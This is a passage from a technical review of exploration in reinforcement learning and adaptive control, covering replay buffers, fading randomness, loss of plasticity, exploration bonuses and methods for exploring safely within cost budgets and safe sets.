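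A year later, de Bruin, Kober and colleagues (2016), in *Improved deep reinforcement learning for robotics through distribution-based experience retention*, measured the decline on a simulated task in which electromagnets position a steel ball. The buffer held the ten most recent episodes, and exploration decreased exponentially. From about episode 1,500, the controller got worse at the task it was practising. Replacing half of the records with randomly chosen states and actions, whose outcomes the simulator calculated, prevented this decline. Replacing all of them made the controller worse at its main task, because the network then spread its accuracy over states that the controller rarely visits.

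In the 2018 experiments, a policy had to swing a pendulum upright with a weak motor and balance it. The buffer held 50 episodes, and exploration fell to a tenth of its initial level by episode 500. After 100 episodes, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction. It then came to favour one direction, the buffer filled with swings in that direction, and by episode 390 the policy could no longer swing the pendulum up the other way. A network uses the same parameters for every state, so updates that refine one swing can damage the other. The favoured direction then changed several times in quick succession, so the critic had to rate actions in states it had not trained on for a long time. By episode 507, the policy could not balance the pendulum at all.

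This failure resembles bursting more than turn-off, because exploration faded on a fixed schedule rather than in response to the learner's uncertainty, and the damage appeared only when the controller returned to neglected states. A burst in a simple adaptive loop produces data that correct the estimates, but in the pendulum the sudden change in the data made training less stable.

The obvious remedy is to keep some old records, but this doesn't always work best. On the pendulum, a random sample the size of 50 episodes, drawn from everything the learner had seen, worked as well as the full history of 3,000. On a version of the magnet task, a small buffer of recent records worked best. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that the magnetic forces are so nonlinear that the network needs all its accuracy in the states it visits. When they raised the sampling rate from 50 to 200 measurements a second,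 recent records alone gave the worst results. Results also varied by task in video games. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) reports that fresher data improved performance on most games but lowered it sharply on two that are hard to explore.

Choosing stored records more carefully can recover part of the loss. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, trained a simulated arm to push a disk to a goal, using a fixed log of 950 episodes with a clear path and 35 with an obstacle in the way. With uniform sampling, the arm succeeded in 49 per cent of the obstacle tasks. Success rose to 69 per cent when the learner sampled more often from 24-step stretches in which the goal's position was unusual, and to 74 per cent when it used labels to draw half of each batch from the obstacle episodes. Success on the tasks with a clear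 path stayed at about 100 per cent with all three sampling methods.

A scripted controller produced this log, so the experiment shows how unbalanced data affect a policy, but not how a policy's own success makes its data unbalanced. No sampling rule can help with events that are missing from the log.

### Fading randomness

A one-step example shows why a policy tends to become less random. Suppose the reward is −(a − a*)², where a* is the best action, and the policy draws a from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected reward is

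−(μ − a*)² − σ²

Random variation therefore lowers the expected reward by σ² wherever the mean is, and a learner that maximises reward will reduce σ. The usual countermeasure is entropy regularisation, which adds a reward for randomness. For a normal distribution, this adds α log σ, where the designer chooses the coefficient α. The best σ is then √(α/2), or about 0.07 if α is 0.01.

The entropy term keeps σ above zero but does not raise it after a change. If a* moves, the best σ in the example stays at 0.07, even though the policy now needs to search for a new action. With a differently shaped reward, the best σ might be larger when the mean is misplaced, but the entropy term itself doesn't respond to change. It also encourages variation of every kind, whereas novelty rewards direct exploration towards unfamiliar states.

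Low randomness slows the search. The learner estimates which way to move μ by comparing the rewards of slightly different actions. If the rewards are noisy, the information in each trial is proportional to σ², just as it was proportional to the square of the input in the integrator. Fading randomness therefore resembles turn-off, since small variations provide little information and the learner assigns no value to getting more. But here the variation shrinks because the policy is succeeding, not because it is uncertain. A policy with little randomness may also still move a robot vigorously, repeating the same movements.

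In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested how much a policy's randomness matters after a change. They trained PPO to move a simulated seven-joint arm to target positions, then locked the base joint and continued training. When they reset σ to its initial value of 1, the policy solved the new task within 100 iterations.

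They then took policies from this stage of retraining and ran them on a real arm with 50 targets. On a scale where a perfect result is 0.1, the average scores were:

| Retraining method | Score on the real arm |
| --- | --- |
| σ reset to 1 | 0.045 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.01 | −0.009 |
| Entropy coefficient 0.001 | −0.012 |
| No entropy term | −0.013 |

The entropy term made little difference at this stage, while the reset helped a lot. The real-arm test used only one policy per method, the one with the median reward in simulation, so it gives little information about how results vary between training runs. The reset also depended on someone knowing that the joint had locked. All the retraining took place in simulation, where large random movements do no harm.

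### Networks that stop learning

Varied data help only if the network can still learn from them. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that standard networks gradually lose this ability, called plasticity. In their clearest test, which involved no control, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of image, then two others, and so on. It classified up to 88 per cent of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear model, or worse. The network did not choose its own data, so neither fading exploration nor a narrowing buffer can explain the decline.

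They also trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, walk on a floor with constant friction. Performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the units in its network had become inactive. Nothing outside the learner had changed, so a similar collapse could happen in other steady environments.

In a second version, the friction changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Two remedies largely preserved its performance: L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and continual backpropagation, which regularly gives a few little-used units new random weights.

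Grieco and colleagues offer a different explanation for the ant. They repeated the changing-friction experiment 100 times and found that σ collapsed along with the reward, while L2 regularisation kept σ higher. When they made standard PPO follow the σ values from a run with L2 regularisation, it did about as well as that run. They also prove that, under certain conditions, PPO's gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ as σ shrinks, so a learning rate that worked earlier can become too large. Reducing the learning rate along with σ prevented the collapse, but the ant's reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.

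Much of the ant network's apparent loss of plasticity may therefore result from declining randomness. That decline cannot explain the image experiments, which have no σ. Loss of plasticity is probably a real and separate problem, but the ant experiment is weaker evidence for it than it first appeared.

Plasticity loss also depends on operating conditions. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that most experiments use artificially abrupt changes and that gradual ones cause much less harm, which is encouraging for equipment that wears slowly. Ordinary noise does not reliably protect against plasticity loss. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions in three simulated control tasks. The noise could help the network stay plastic in easier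 settings but speed up the loss in harder ones. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable critic updates were a bigger problem than gradual loss of plasticity.

A controller whose network can no longer learn may look as if it has turned off, because it keeps its old behaviour after the plant changes. But the mechanism is different, so a large enough probing signal, which ends turn-off, does not help a network that cannot learn from the results.

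### Penalties that favour inactivity

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer while a coffee mug stood in the way. They measured safety at each step by the mug's tilt in degrees, or 90 if it lay flat. One of their methods, Safe EWC, subtracts five times this number from the reward, so a fallen mug lowers the reward by 450 per step.

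Such a penalty can stop learning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that completing a task earns a reward of 1,000 and that a fallen mug lies flat for 100 steps, for a total penalty of 45,000. Even if every attempt completes the task, trying is worthwhile only if the mug falls in fewer than one attempt in 45. Early in training, the arm will knock it over more often than that, so the best policy at that level of skill is to stay away from the mug. The arm then gets no practice at moving past it. As in turn-off, the risk of acting reduces activity, and the lack of activity keeps the risk high. Here, however, the designer sets the penalty and can therefore introduce it gradually or let the arm practise first where spills do no harm.

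Coursey and colleagues compared several methods on this arm and on a simulated two-legged runner with a speed limit. CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID train under a limit on expected cost, and the last two apply it by adjusting the weight of a penalty as they learn.

| Method | Arm: tasks completed | Arm: cost | Runner: reward | Runner: cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no safety term | 89% | 112,210 | 2,079 | 7,368 |
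| CPO | 85% | 68,818 | 1,536 | 496 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 | 1,631 | 393 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% | 55,758 | 1,554 | 831 |
| CPPO-PID | 1% | 18,057 | 1,488 | 577 |

On the arm, CPPO-PID had the lowest cost and completed almost no tasks. A policy that had learned to do almost nothing would produce these results, but one that moved the arm without finishing any task could produce similar ones. Low reward with a cost far below the permitted limit would be clearer evidence of passivity, because the policy could do more without exceeding the limit but doesn't.

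Penalties do not always have this effect. On the runner, CPPO-PID kept 72 per cent of PPO's reward and cut the cost by 92 per cent. This is probably because the runner can earn most of the reward by staying just below the speed limit, whereas the arm has to pass the mug before it can complete anything.

A policy can also have a low cost because it performs the task poorly. A method that mixed old and new experience had a cost of only 667 on the runner, but its reward was also low, at 505, because the robot never learned to run fast enough to break the limit often.

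### Adapting, remembering and staying within limits

The runner also lost a leg or got one back every million steps. Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting as the performance it had lost when it returned to a condition it had already practised, divided by the reward gained through learning. Forgetting was 0.24 for PPO, 0.59 for CPO and 0.18 for Safe EWC, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered in earlier conditions.

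No method did well on everything. Safe EWC had the lowest cost on the runner and forgot little, but it completed few of the arm's tasks. Protecting old parameters without a safety penalty kept the arm's success at 88 per cent, but its cost was higher than PPO's. CPO completed most of the arm's tasks at a lower cost than PPO, but its violations jumped when the button task began and again when that task returned, although the rule about the mug had never changed.

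The conflict occurs in these simulations, but its size is uncertain. Coursey and colleagues ran each method only five times, and the standard deviation of PPO's cost on the arm was more than twice the mean. CPPO-PID forgot no more than PPO on the runner, so a safety constraint doesn't necessarily increase forgetting. The experiments also left out two difficulties of real plants, since the learners had information about when conditions had changed and the constraints had to hold only on average.

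Constraints that change with conditions may reduce the conflict. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, simulated a car merging onto a motorway in changing traffic. Without constraints, the car averaged 165 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed constraints reduced these to 4.8 and 119. Constraints that tightened when the system forecast more dangerous traffic reduced them to 1.6 and 110, which is two thirds fewer violations and 8 per cent less reward than with fixed constraints. However, the system read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, while a real car would have to infer them from its sensors.

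### Frozen policies

Dohare and colleagues point out that almost all applications of deep learning stop training before deployment. After that, none of these processes can make the policy more passive, but successful operation does not make it bolder either. Saxena and Scheinker's arm, trained with uniform sampling, would keep failing about half of its obstacle tasks no matter how often it encountered them.

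The causes therefore lie in training: the range of simulated conditions, the balance of the logged data and the weight of any penalty. This makes a frozen policy easier to check. Engineers can test it in a simulator under conditions that steady operation never produces, and the results remain valid as long as the simulator matches the plant.

Restarting training may not be enough to make the policy adapt. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained on stored data lose plasticity before they begin to learn in operation. The proposed remedy, REFIT, trains a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy, then continues training that network. The new network starts as cautious as the old one because it imitates its actions, but it should be better able to change if new data show that larger actions are worthwhile.

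## Can an exploration bonus keep a controller testing its limits?

An exploration bonus is a term in the objective that rewards actions expected to reduce uncertainty. It can keep a controller probing as long as the controller's model has enough uncertainty. In a steady environment, that uncertainty usually fades, even if the plant has changed.

### From caution to active learning

For the integrator with a noise variance of 1, an input u raises the precision of the gain estimate by the fraction Pu². This fraction is a simple measure of the information gained. Subtracting λ times this amount from the expected squared error gives

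(r − b̂u)² + Pu² + 1 − λPu²

and the input that minimises it is

u = b̂r / (b̂² + (1 − λ)P)

With λ = 0, this is the cautious law. At λ = 1, the reward for information cancels the penalty for uncertainty, which leaves certainty equivalence. Above 1, the controller uses larger inputs than it would under certainty equivalence, in order to learn. Ritschel parameterizes the same family by ρ = λ − 1.

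The inputs for b̂ = 0.1, P = 1 and r = 1 are very sensitive to λ:

| λ | Input | Variance P after the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1.005 | 20 | 0.0025 |
| 1.009 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The formula holds only while its denominator is positive, which here means λ below 1.01. At or above that value, a larger input always scores better, so only the actuator's limit bounds it. This threshold also depends on the estimated gain and P. If P rises to 1.5, λ = 1.005 gives an input of 40, and at P = 2 there is no finite optimal input. If the estimated gain and P are both 1, the same λ raises the input only half a per cent above its certainty-equivalent value. A designer therefore can't fix one value of λ above 1 and expect moderate probing in all conditions.

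The formula also gives no input when r = 0, for any λ in the valid range, and this weakness matters more in a steady environment. The bonus only enlarges a correction the controller would make anyway, so it adds nothing at the set-point. Noise keeps pushing an integrator off its set-point, but a quieter plant may stay there for months. Ritschel also lists a cruder remedy, which sets a minimum size for the input and gives it the same sign as the cautious input. The cautious input is zero at the set-point, so this remedy doesn't help there either unless the designer chooses a sign.

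The problem arises because the bonus and the cost both grow with u². A bonus with diminishing returns, λ log(1 + Pu²), avoids this. At the set-point, the best input is still zero for λ up to 1 + b̂²/P, but its size grows smoothly as λ rises above that value. With λ = 2 and the same estimate, the best input is ±0.99, and applying it once halves the variance. These two equally good inputs illustrate Ritschel's warning that an extended cost function may have several local minima.

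### Confidence bounds and optimism

Bandit algorithms add the bonus to the estimated reward of each action. The standard upper confidence bound algorithm, in the form Garivier and Moulines use, chooses the action i with the highest value of

X̄ᵢ + B √(ξ log t / Nᵢ)

where X̄ᵢ is the action's average reward so far, Nᵢ the number of times the learner has tried it, t the current step, B the largest possible reward and ξ a constant. With B = 1 and ξ = 1/2, an action with 100 trials has a bonus of 0.21 at step 10,000 and 0.26 at step one million. The bonus of a neglected action does rise, so the learner eventually tries it again, but slowly enough to cause the T / log T losses described earlier. Thompson sampling replaces the upper bound with a random draw from the plausible rewards. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Thompson Sampling-Based Learning and Control for Unknown Dynamic Systems*,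 use it to choose among control laws for nonlinear plants.

In linear-quadratic control, the same idea applies to whole models. The controller keeps a set of plants that fit the data, picks the one with the lowest achievable cost, and applies the best feedback for it. Suppose the set consists of the five plants listed earlier, which all behave identically under a gain of 0.618. The most favourable has b = 0 and costs 1.171 per step with no control input, so the optimistic controller stops acting. If a and b are actually both 1, the state then stops shrinking to 0.382 of its value at each step, and a short run of data is usually enough to rule out b = 0. The controller then moves on to the next most favourable plant. It learns without added noise because acting on an overly favourable model produces data that contradict it.

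In *Optimism-Based Adaptive Regulation of Linear-Quadratic Systems*, Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2017) extended the √T regret bound for optimistic control, up to logarithmic factors, to any plant that some linear feedback can stabilise. They also allowed heavier-tailed noise than earlier proofs. However, optimistic exploration can disturb the plant more than random probing. If the true plant in the example has a = 1.618 and b = 2, the state grows by 62 per cent per step while the controller does nothing. If stability is a concern, Faradonbeh and colleagues recommend running a separate stabilising algorithm first.

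Searching over plausible models takes a lot of computation for nonlinear plants. According to *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), the most efficient known method adds one artificial input for every state variable, so a simulated humanoid with 21 inputs and 67 state variables would need 88 inputs. Sukhija and colleagues instead plan with the average model and add λ times the model's uncertainty to the reward at each step. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions about the plant, a large enough λ makes the resulting score an optimistic estimate of the true return with high probability, though in practice they tune λ.

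### Rewards for novelty

The simplest novelty bonus depends on how often the learner has taken an action in a state. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes bonuses that shrink as 1/√N(s, a), where N(s, a) is that count. When the count reaches 100, the bonus is a tenth of its initial size. Counting works for a small table of states, but a plant with continuous measurements almost never returns to exactly the same state, so learners need a substitute for the count.

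Random network distillation (RND) is a common one. It uses a network f with fixed random weights and trains a second network f̂ to copy its output on the states the learner has visited. The bonus is the error of the copy:

bonus(s) = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The copy is usually accurate in familiar states and poor in new ones.

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, tested this bonus on learners that had become physically passive. Most simulated training returns the robot to a starting position at regular intervals. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed these resets, a two-joint arm often stayed still or jammed against a joint limit for long periods, and a four-legged robot in a corridor stood motionless against the walls. In most of ten runs, each a million steps long, the arm failed to learn or learned much more slowly. An RND bonus recovered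 the lost performance on both tasks.

A method that needs less computation also did so, and learned faster in the median run. It normalises the signals inside the networks and gives the policy's randomness a fixed weight whenever the average reward over 100 steps is no better than over the previous 100. A real robot arm learned the task with the reward-triggered randomness alone, but failed when normalisation was added. Farrahi and Mahmood made only one run of each version, and did not try RND on the arm.

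The designer also has to choose what counts as new. Katayama, Koda and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Bipedal Locomotion on Gear-Driven Humanoid Robot Using Foot-Mounted IMUs*, trained a policy in simulation for a humanoid 24 centimetres tall. Without a bonus, the policy barely lifted its feet, apparently to avoid falling, even though the reward included a term for lifting them. They added an RND bonus that depended only on foot positions and terrain shape, so novelty in other quantities, such as joint speeds, earned nothing. They report this as an observation from training, without a measured comparison.

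### Rewards for expected information

A more direct bonus estimates how much the next measurement would teach the learner about the plant. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, use

Σⱼ log(1 + σⱼ²(s, a) / σ²)

where σⱼ is the model's uncertainty about the j-th quantity it predicts and σ² is the noise variance. For the integrator with unit noise, this is exactly log(1 + Pu²). With neural networks, the learner usually trains several models on the same data and takes their disagreement as the uncertainty.

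The SOMBRL experiments use this uncertainty directly as the bonus, without the logarithm. In the most relevant one, a radio-controlled car had to learn a parking manoeuvre that involved drifting, with a reward that gave little guidance along the way. With the bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 real-world trials. Without the bonus, the same method succeeded in one of five attempts, and in the other four the car ended up staying at its starting position. In simulation, the two versions performed about equally when the reward gave more guidance.

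Sukhija and colleagues also added a penalty for large actions to two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and spinning an object with a finger. The learner without a bonus solved neither task, while the one with a bonus earned much higher rewards. They cite earlier work in which even a small action penalty led greedy learners to settle on small actions. Together with the car experiment, these results are good evidence that a bonus can prevent passivity during training, but none of the experiments includes a long steady period after the learner has mastered its task.

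### Fading and renewal

A bonus normally fades as data accumulate. For example, with the logarithmic bonus at λ = 2, an estimate that stays at 0.1, and an integrator that starts each step at its set-point, each input moves the variance halfway to 0.01. Probing shrinks toward zero as the variance approaches that value, where the standard deviation equals the estimate.

If the gain drifts, the controller has to keep exploring. When drift adds 0.02 to the variance at each step, as in the earlier example of turn-off, the variance settles at 0.05 instead. The controller then applies inputs of about 3.7 in one direction or the other indefinitely, which raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.8. With λ = 1.5, the expected squared error falls to about 1.38, but the variance settles at 0.08.

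This renewal works because the model includes drift, which visit counts and RND leave out. The RND bonus depends only on the state, so it stays low in familiar states even if a worn actuator now responds differently there. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) points out that the rate at which this bonus fades is also not well defined, because it depends on how the network learns.

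Discarding old data is a more general way to renew a bonus. The sliding-window version of the confidence-bound algorithm computes X̄ᵢ and Nᵢ from only the last τ steps. If the learner has not tried an action within the window, Nᵢ is zero and the bonus is infinite, so the learner tries it again. The discounted version applies a forgetting factor γ to past trials, so its memory is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps long.

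The cost of renewal never ends. Take the earlier pair of actions, which succeed 50 and 40 per cent of the time, with B = 1 and ξ = 1/2 in the formula. Treating the observed averages as exact gives these rough figures:

| Window τ | Trials of the worse action per window | Share of all steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 130 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 310 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |

A longer window wastes fewer steps, but outdated rewards then influence the learner for longer after a change. Garivier and Moulines prove that the number of wrong choices is at most of order

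T log τ / τ + Cτ

where C is the number of changes in T steps. The first term is the continuing cost of retesting and the second the cost of slow adjustment. If changes keep arriving at a steady rate c per step, the best window has a fixed length, and the bound on regret grows in proportion to T, with a loss per step of order √(c log(1/c)). They also simulated an action whose success rate rose and fell smoothly, which is closer to gradual wear. The discounted and sliding-window versions tracked the cycles, while the standard algorithm failed to identify the better action.

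*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) applies the same remedy to optimistic control of nonlinear plants. The learner either resets its data periodically or keeps a sliding window of recent data, so the model's uncertainty reflects only recent experience.

Farrahi and Mahmood's rule adds randomness when average reward fails to improve, so it doesn't need an estimate of uncertainty. But once a controller has reached its best performance, its average reward will fail to improve about half the time by chance, so the rule would keep adding randomness.

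Whether the bonus renews also depends on what uncertainty the model can represent. The worn actuator described earlier carries out small commands correctly but can no longer apply more than 10. If the model has a single gain, and small commands have reduced the standard deviation of its estimate to 0.01, the information bonus for a command of 15 is only about 0.02. The model applies the same gain to small and large commands, so the bonus gives the controller almost no reason to test the limit. A flexible model whose uncertainty grows away from its data would give a large bonus for that command. With a sliding window, that bonus would return some time after each test, so the controller would in effect schedule its own tests.

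### Attraction to noise

If a learner gets a bonus for raw prediction error, a source of pure randomness will keep producing that bonus, because the learner can never learn to predict it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a learner that stops to watch a screen of random images. It does no harm in the integrator, because the noise is the same whatever the input. But if a valve makes the flow turbulent at one opening, the bonus would draw the controller to that opening and keep it there.

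*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that a learner with this bonus failed completely when some cells of its environment were random. A common alternative rewards learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error after each update. That learner did better, but its final model error averaged 2.94, worse than the 2.35 from purely random movement. A single noisy observation can make the error appear to fall when the learner has learned nothing. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a survey of curiosity methods, explains the proposed remedy, which is to learn how much error to expect and reward only the difference between actual and expected error. With this remedy, the model error fell below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps earlier than with learning progress. Random movement did fairly well only because the environment was open, and it would do much worse in a maze.

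Information bonuses based on disagreement between models should resist noise better. Given enough data, all the models learn the same average for a random quantity, so they agree about it even though none can predict it. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CIG* by adding a random distraction, which the learner's actions could affect, to several simulated tasks. In three grid worlds, RND and three other methods that don't use disagreement almost never succeeded, while two disagreement methods kept succeeding. The result was similar for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, although plain disagreement also performed somewhat worse there. Their own bonus, which subtracts information that earlier steps of the same plan would already provide, kept nearly all of its performance. On a button puzzle, however, RND also performed well despite the distraction.

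This defence may be less reliable when the plant drifts. Joseph and colleagues estimate the noise level from how badly the models fit their training data. After the plant changes, the models also fit old records badly, so the learner could mistake the change for noise and reduce the bonus just when its model is out of date.

### No allowance for danger

None of these bonuses distinguishes a harmless surprise from a damaging one. In the integrator, the bonus is largest for the most extreme command the actuator can deliver. A flexible model makes this worse in one respect, because it is most uncertain about conditions the plant has never experienced, some of which operators avoid for good reason.

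*An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (Loxley, 2025) studies environments with traps, states a learner can enter but never leave. A learner that always takes the most informative next action may enter a trap early and lose the chance to explore the rest of the environment. Loxley therefore forbids the actions that lead into traps until a chosen time. In the simplest example, with 20 steps available, the best policy stays out of the trap for six steps and enters it on the seventh, because there is also something to learn inside. This policy is optimal for collecting information, but it would be unsafe on a real plant if the trap were a burnt-out motor.

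If the objective only subtracts a penalty for damage, a large enough exploration bonus can outweigh that penalty. Some methods therefore keep the optimistic objective but impose a separate limit on damage.

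## How can a controller explore without breaking its constraints?

A controller can explore safely by trying only actions that it can show to be safe from what it already knows, then using the results to widen the range of actions it can try. The definition of safe varies between methods. Some limit the expected total cost of a run, which can still allow the controller to break the plant's limits often. Others aim to keep the plant within its limits at every step, with high probability.

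### Cost budgets and hard limits

Researchers usually express a limit on total cost as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step the learner receives a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 whenever the output is outside its permitted range. Let J_r(π) and J_c(π) be the expected total reward and cost of a run under policy π, usually with later amounts discounted. The learner looks for the policy that maximizes J_r(π) while keeping J_c(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost budget.

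Many learners solve this problem through its Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. The learner repeatedly adjusts the policy to increase L, then raises λ if the cost is above its limit or lowers λ if the cost is below it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold policy gets a reward of 100 per run and breaks the limit on 20 steps, while a cautious policy gets 60 and never breaks it. The constraint allows an average of 5 violations per run. L is then 100 − 15λ for the bold policy and 60 + 5λ for the cautious one, and the two are equal at λ = 2. When λ is below 2, the learner chooses the bold policy and exceeds the allowed average, so λ rises; when λ is above 2, it chooses the cautious policy and λ falls. The best combination uses the bold policy in a quarter of the runs, which gives an average reward of 70 and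 an average of 5 violations. This meets the constraint, but one run in four still breaks the limit on 20 steps.

Spreading the violations evenly does not help if a single one is unacceptable. If each of a run's 1,000 steps has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a violation, the expected number of violations is again 5, and only 0.7 per cent of runs have none. For 95 per cent of runs to have none, the expected number per run would have to be about 0.05.

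A very small budget d gives some protection at every step, because if each violation costs at least 1 and there is no discounting, the probability of any violation in a run is at most d. Conversely, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* that a policy that respects the limits at every step also satisfies a constraint on expected cost.

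### Exploring within a cost budget

Learners that reuse stored data often explore by shifting each action in the direction favoured by an optimistic estimate of the reward, ignoring cost. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) proposes COX-Q, an algorithm that also considers cost. When the estimated future cost is within budget, COX-Q shifts the action towards higher reward, but only as far as the estimated cost stays within budget. When the estimated cost is already over budget, it allows only shifts that neither raise the estimated cost nor lower the estimated reward. It also limits the size of all shifts when recent costs have been too high.

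These rules work only if the cost estimates are accurate, and COX-Q does not guarantee any limit on costs during learning. In simulated robots with a speed limit, where each violation gives the learner immediate feedback, training costs mostly stayed near or below the budget of 5 per 1,000 steps. In navigation tasks, where costs were rare, the learner underestimated them early in training and exceeded the budget.

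Li and colleagues also simulated driving in traffic. The table compares their results for overtaking on a two-lane road with those of two earlier methods, CAL and ORAC. CAL uses deliberately high cost estimates, and ORAC explores towards high reward and low cost without limiting the cost of exploring.

| Method | Collisions and road departures in training | Collisions in 2,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
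| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAL | 1,544 | 186 | 1 |
| ORAC | 3,215 | 97 | 887 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 | 99 | 0 |

ORAC failed to reach its goal in time in 44 per cent of the test drives, which suggests a passive policy. COX-Q had about as many collisions but did not have this problem. Constrained exploration can therefore reduce passivity as well as risk, although Li and colleagues trained each driving policy only once. COX-Q was still far from safe, with about 50 collisions per 1,000 drives. The cost limit was 0.01 and each collision had a cost of 10, so the limit allowed one collision per 1,000 drives, ignoring discounting.

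Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that their algorithm, SOOPER, stays within budget while it learns. SOOPER needs a backup controller, a cautious policy that is safe from the start and may come from a simulator or stored data. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking that action and then handing over to the backup. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise, the backup chooses the action.

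For example, suppose the budget is 10 and the run has used 4. If the pessimistic forecast for the rest of the run is 5, the total is 9, so the new action goes ahead. If the forecast is 7, the total is 11, so the backup takes over. As the learner collects data, its forecasts become less pessimistic and it can go further before handing over to the backup.

SOOPER plans its exploration in a learned model of the plant, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. In the model, a run ends whenever the backup would take over, and the learner receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there. The learner therefore looks for ways to earn more reward than the backup without triggering it. It also receives a bonus for exploring where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to collect data, including data that would enlarge the set of policies it can safely use.

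With high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. The proof assumes that:

- the noise is Gaussian, and independent from step to step;
- the plant's response, the reward and the cost change no faster than known rates;
- the plant's response has a known limit on its complexity, and the model's confidence ranges contain the true response;
- the backup satisfies the constraint under every plausible model, and from no state does it cost more than the optimal policy.

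Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Training began with a policy from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to about twice that of the initial policy, and the measured cost stayed within budget throughout. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the guarantee limits expected cost, so an individual run may still exceed the budget. SOOPER also needs to return to a starting state after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave open how to provide guarantees for individual states and how to learn from one continuous run. A controller in a steady environment usually faces the second problem and often the first.

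### Expanding a safe set

A controller can respect a limit at every step by starting with a small safe set and enlarging it through tests near the set's edge. Prajapat and colleagues trace this approach to safe Bayesian optimisation, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015 with the SafeOpt algorithm.

A valve shows how the method works. The numbers are invented. The pressure must stay below 10 bar, readings are accurate to within 0.5 bar, and engineers know that the pressure changes by at most 2 bar per unit of valve opening. The valve normally stays at opening 0. The controller proceeds as follows:

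1. Start from a known safe point. At opening 0 the reading is 4 bar, so the true pressure is at most 4.5.
2. Bound the unknown function elsewhere. At opening u, the pressure is at most 4.5 + 2u.
3. Consider only tests whose pessimistic bound is within the limit. Here these are openings up to 2.75.
4. Prefer tests that could enlarge the set. A reading at 2.75 can reveal more about larger openings than another reading at 0.
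5. Before each test, check that there is a safe way back. Then run the test, update the bounds and repeat.

The readings might be as follows:

| Opening tested | Reading in bar | Largest opening shown to be safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2.75 |
| 2.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | 8.5 | 6.75 |

The controller has more than doubled its safe range without risking a violation. The steps get smaller as the pressure approaches the limit, and expansion stops at a reading of 9.5 bar because the measurement could be wrong. But if the pressure can change by 4 bar per unit, the controller may break the limit while its calculations show no danger.

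Most methods use a Gaussian process instead of a single maximum slope. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives an estimate and a confidence range at every point. The range widens with distance from the data.

A return to a safe state is harder to guarantee when the plant has momentum. A valve can be closed again after a bad reading, but a drone flying towards a wall needs room to brake, and its braking distance depends on dynamics the controller is still learning. Many earlier methods avoided this problem by resetting the plant between tests or by assuming that the controller could steer it exactly to the chosen test point.

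Prajapat and colleagues remove both assumptions. Their controller keeps a set of plausible models and considers only plans that, under every model, satisfy all constraints and end in a known safe set. Among these, it looks for a plan that would visit a poorly understood state under at least one plausible model. If the plant follows the path that model predicts, the controller collects data at that state. If the plant departs far enough from the path, the model was inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data from that point improve it.

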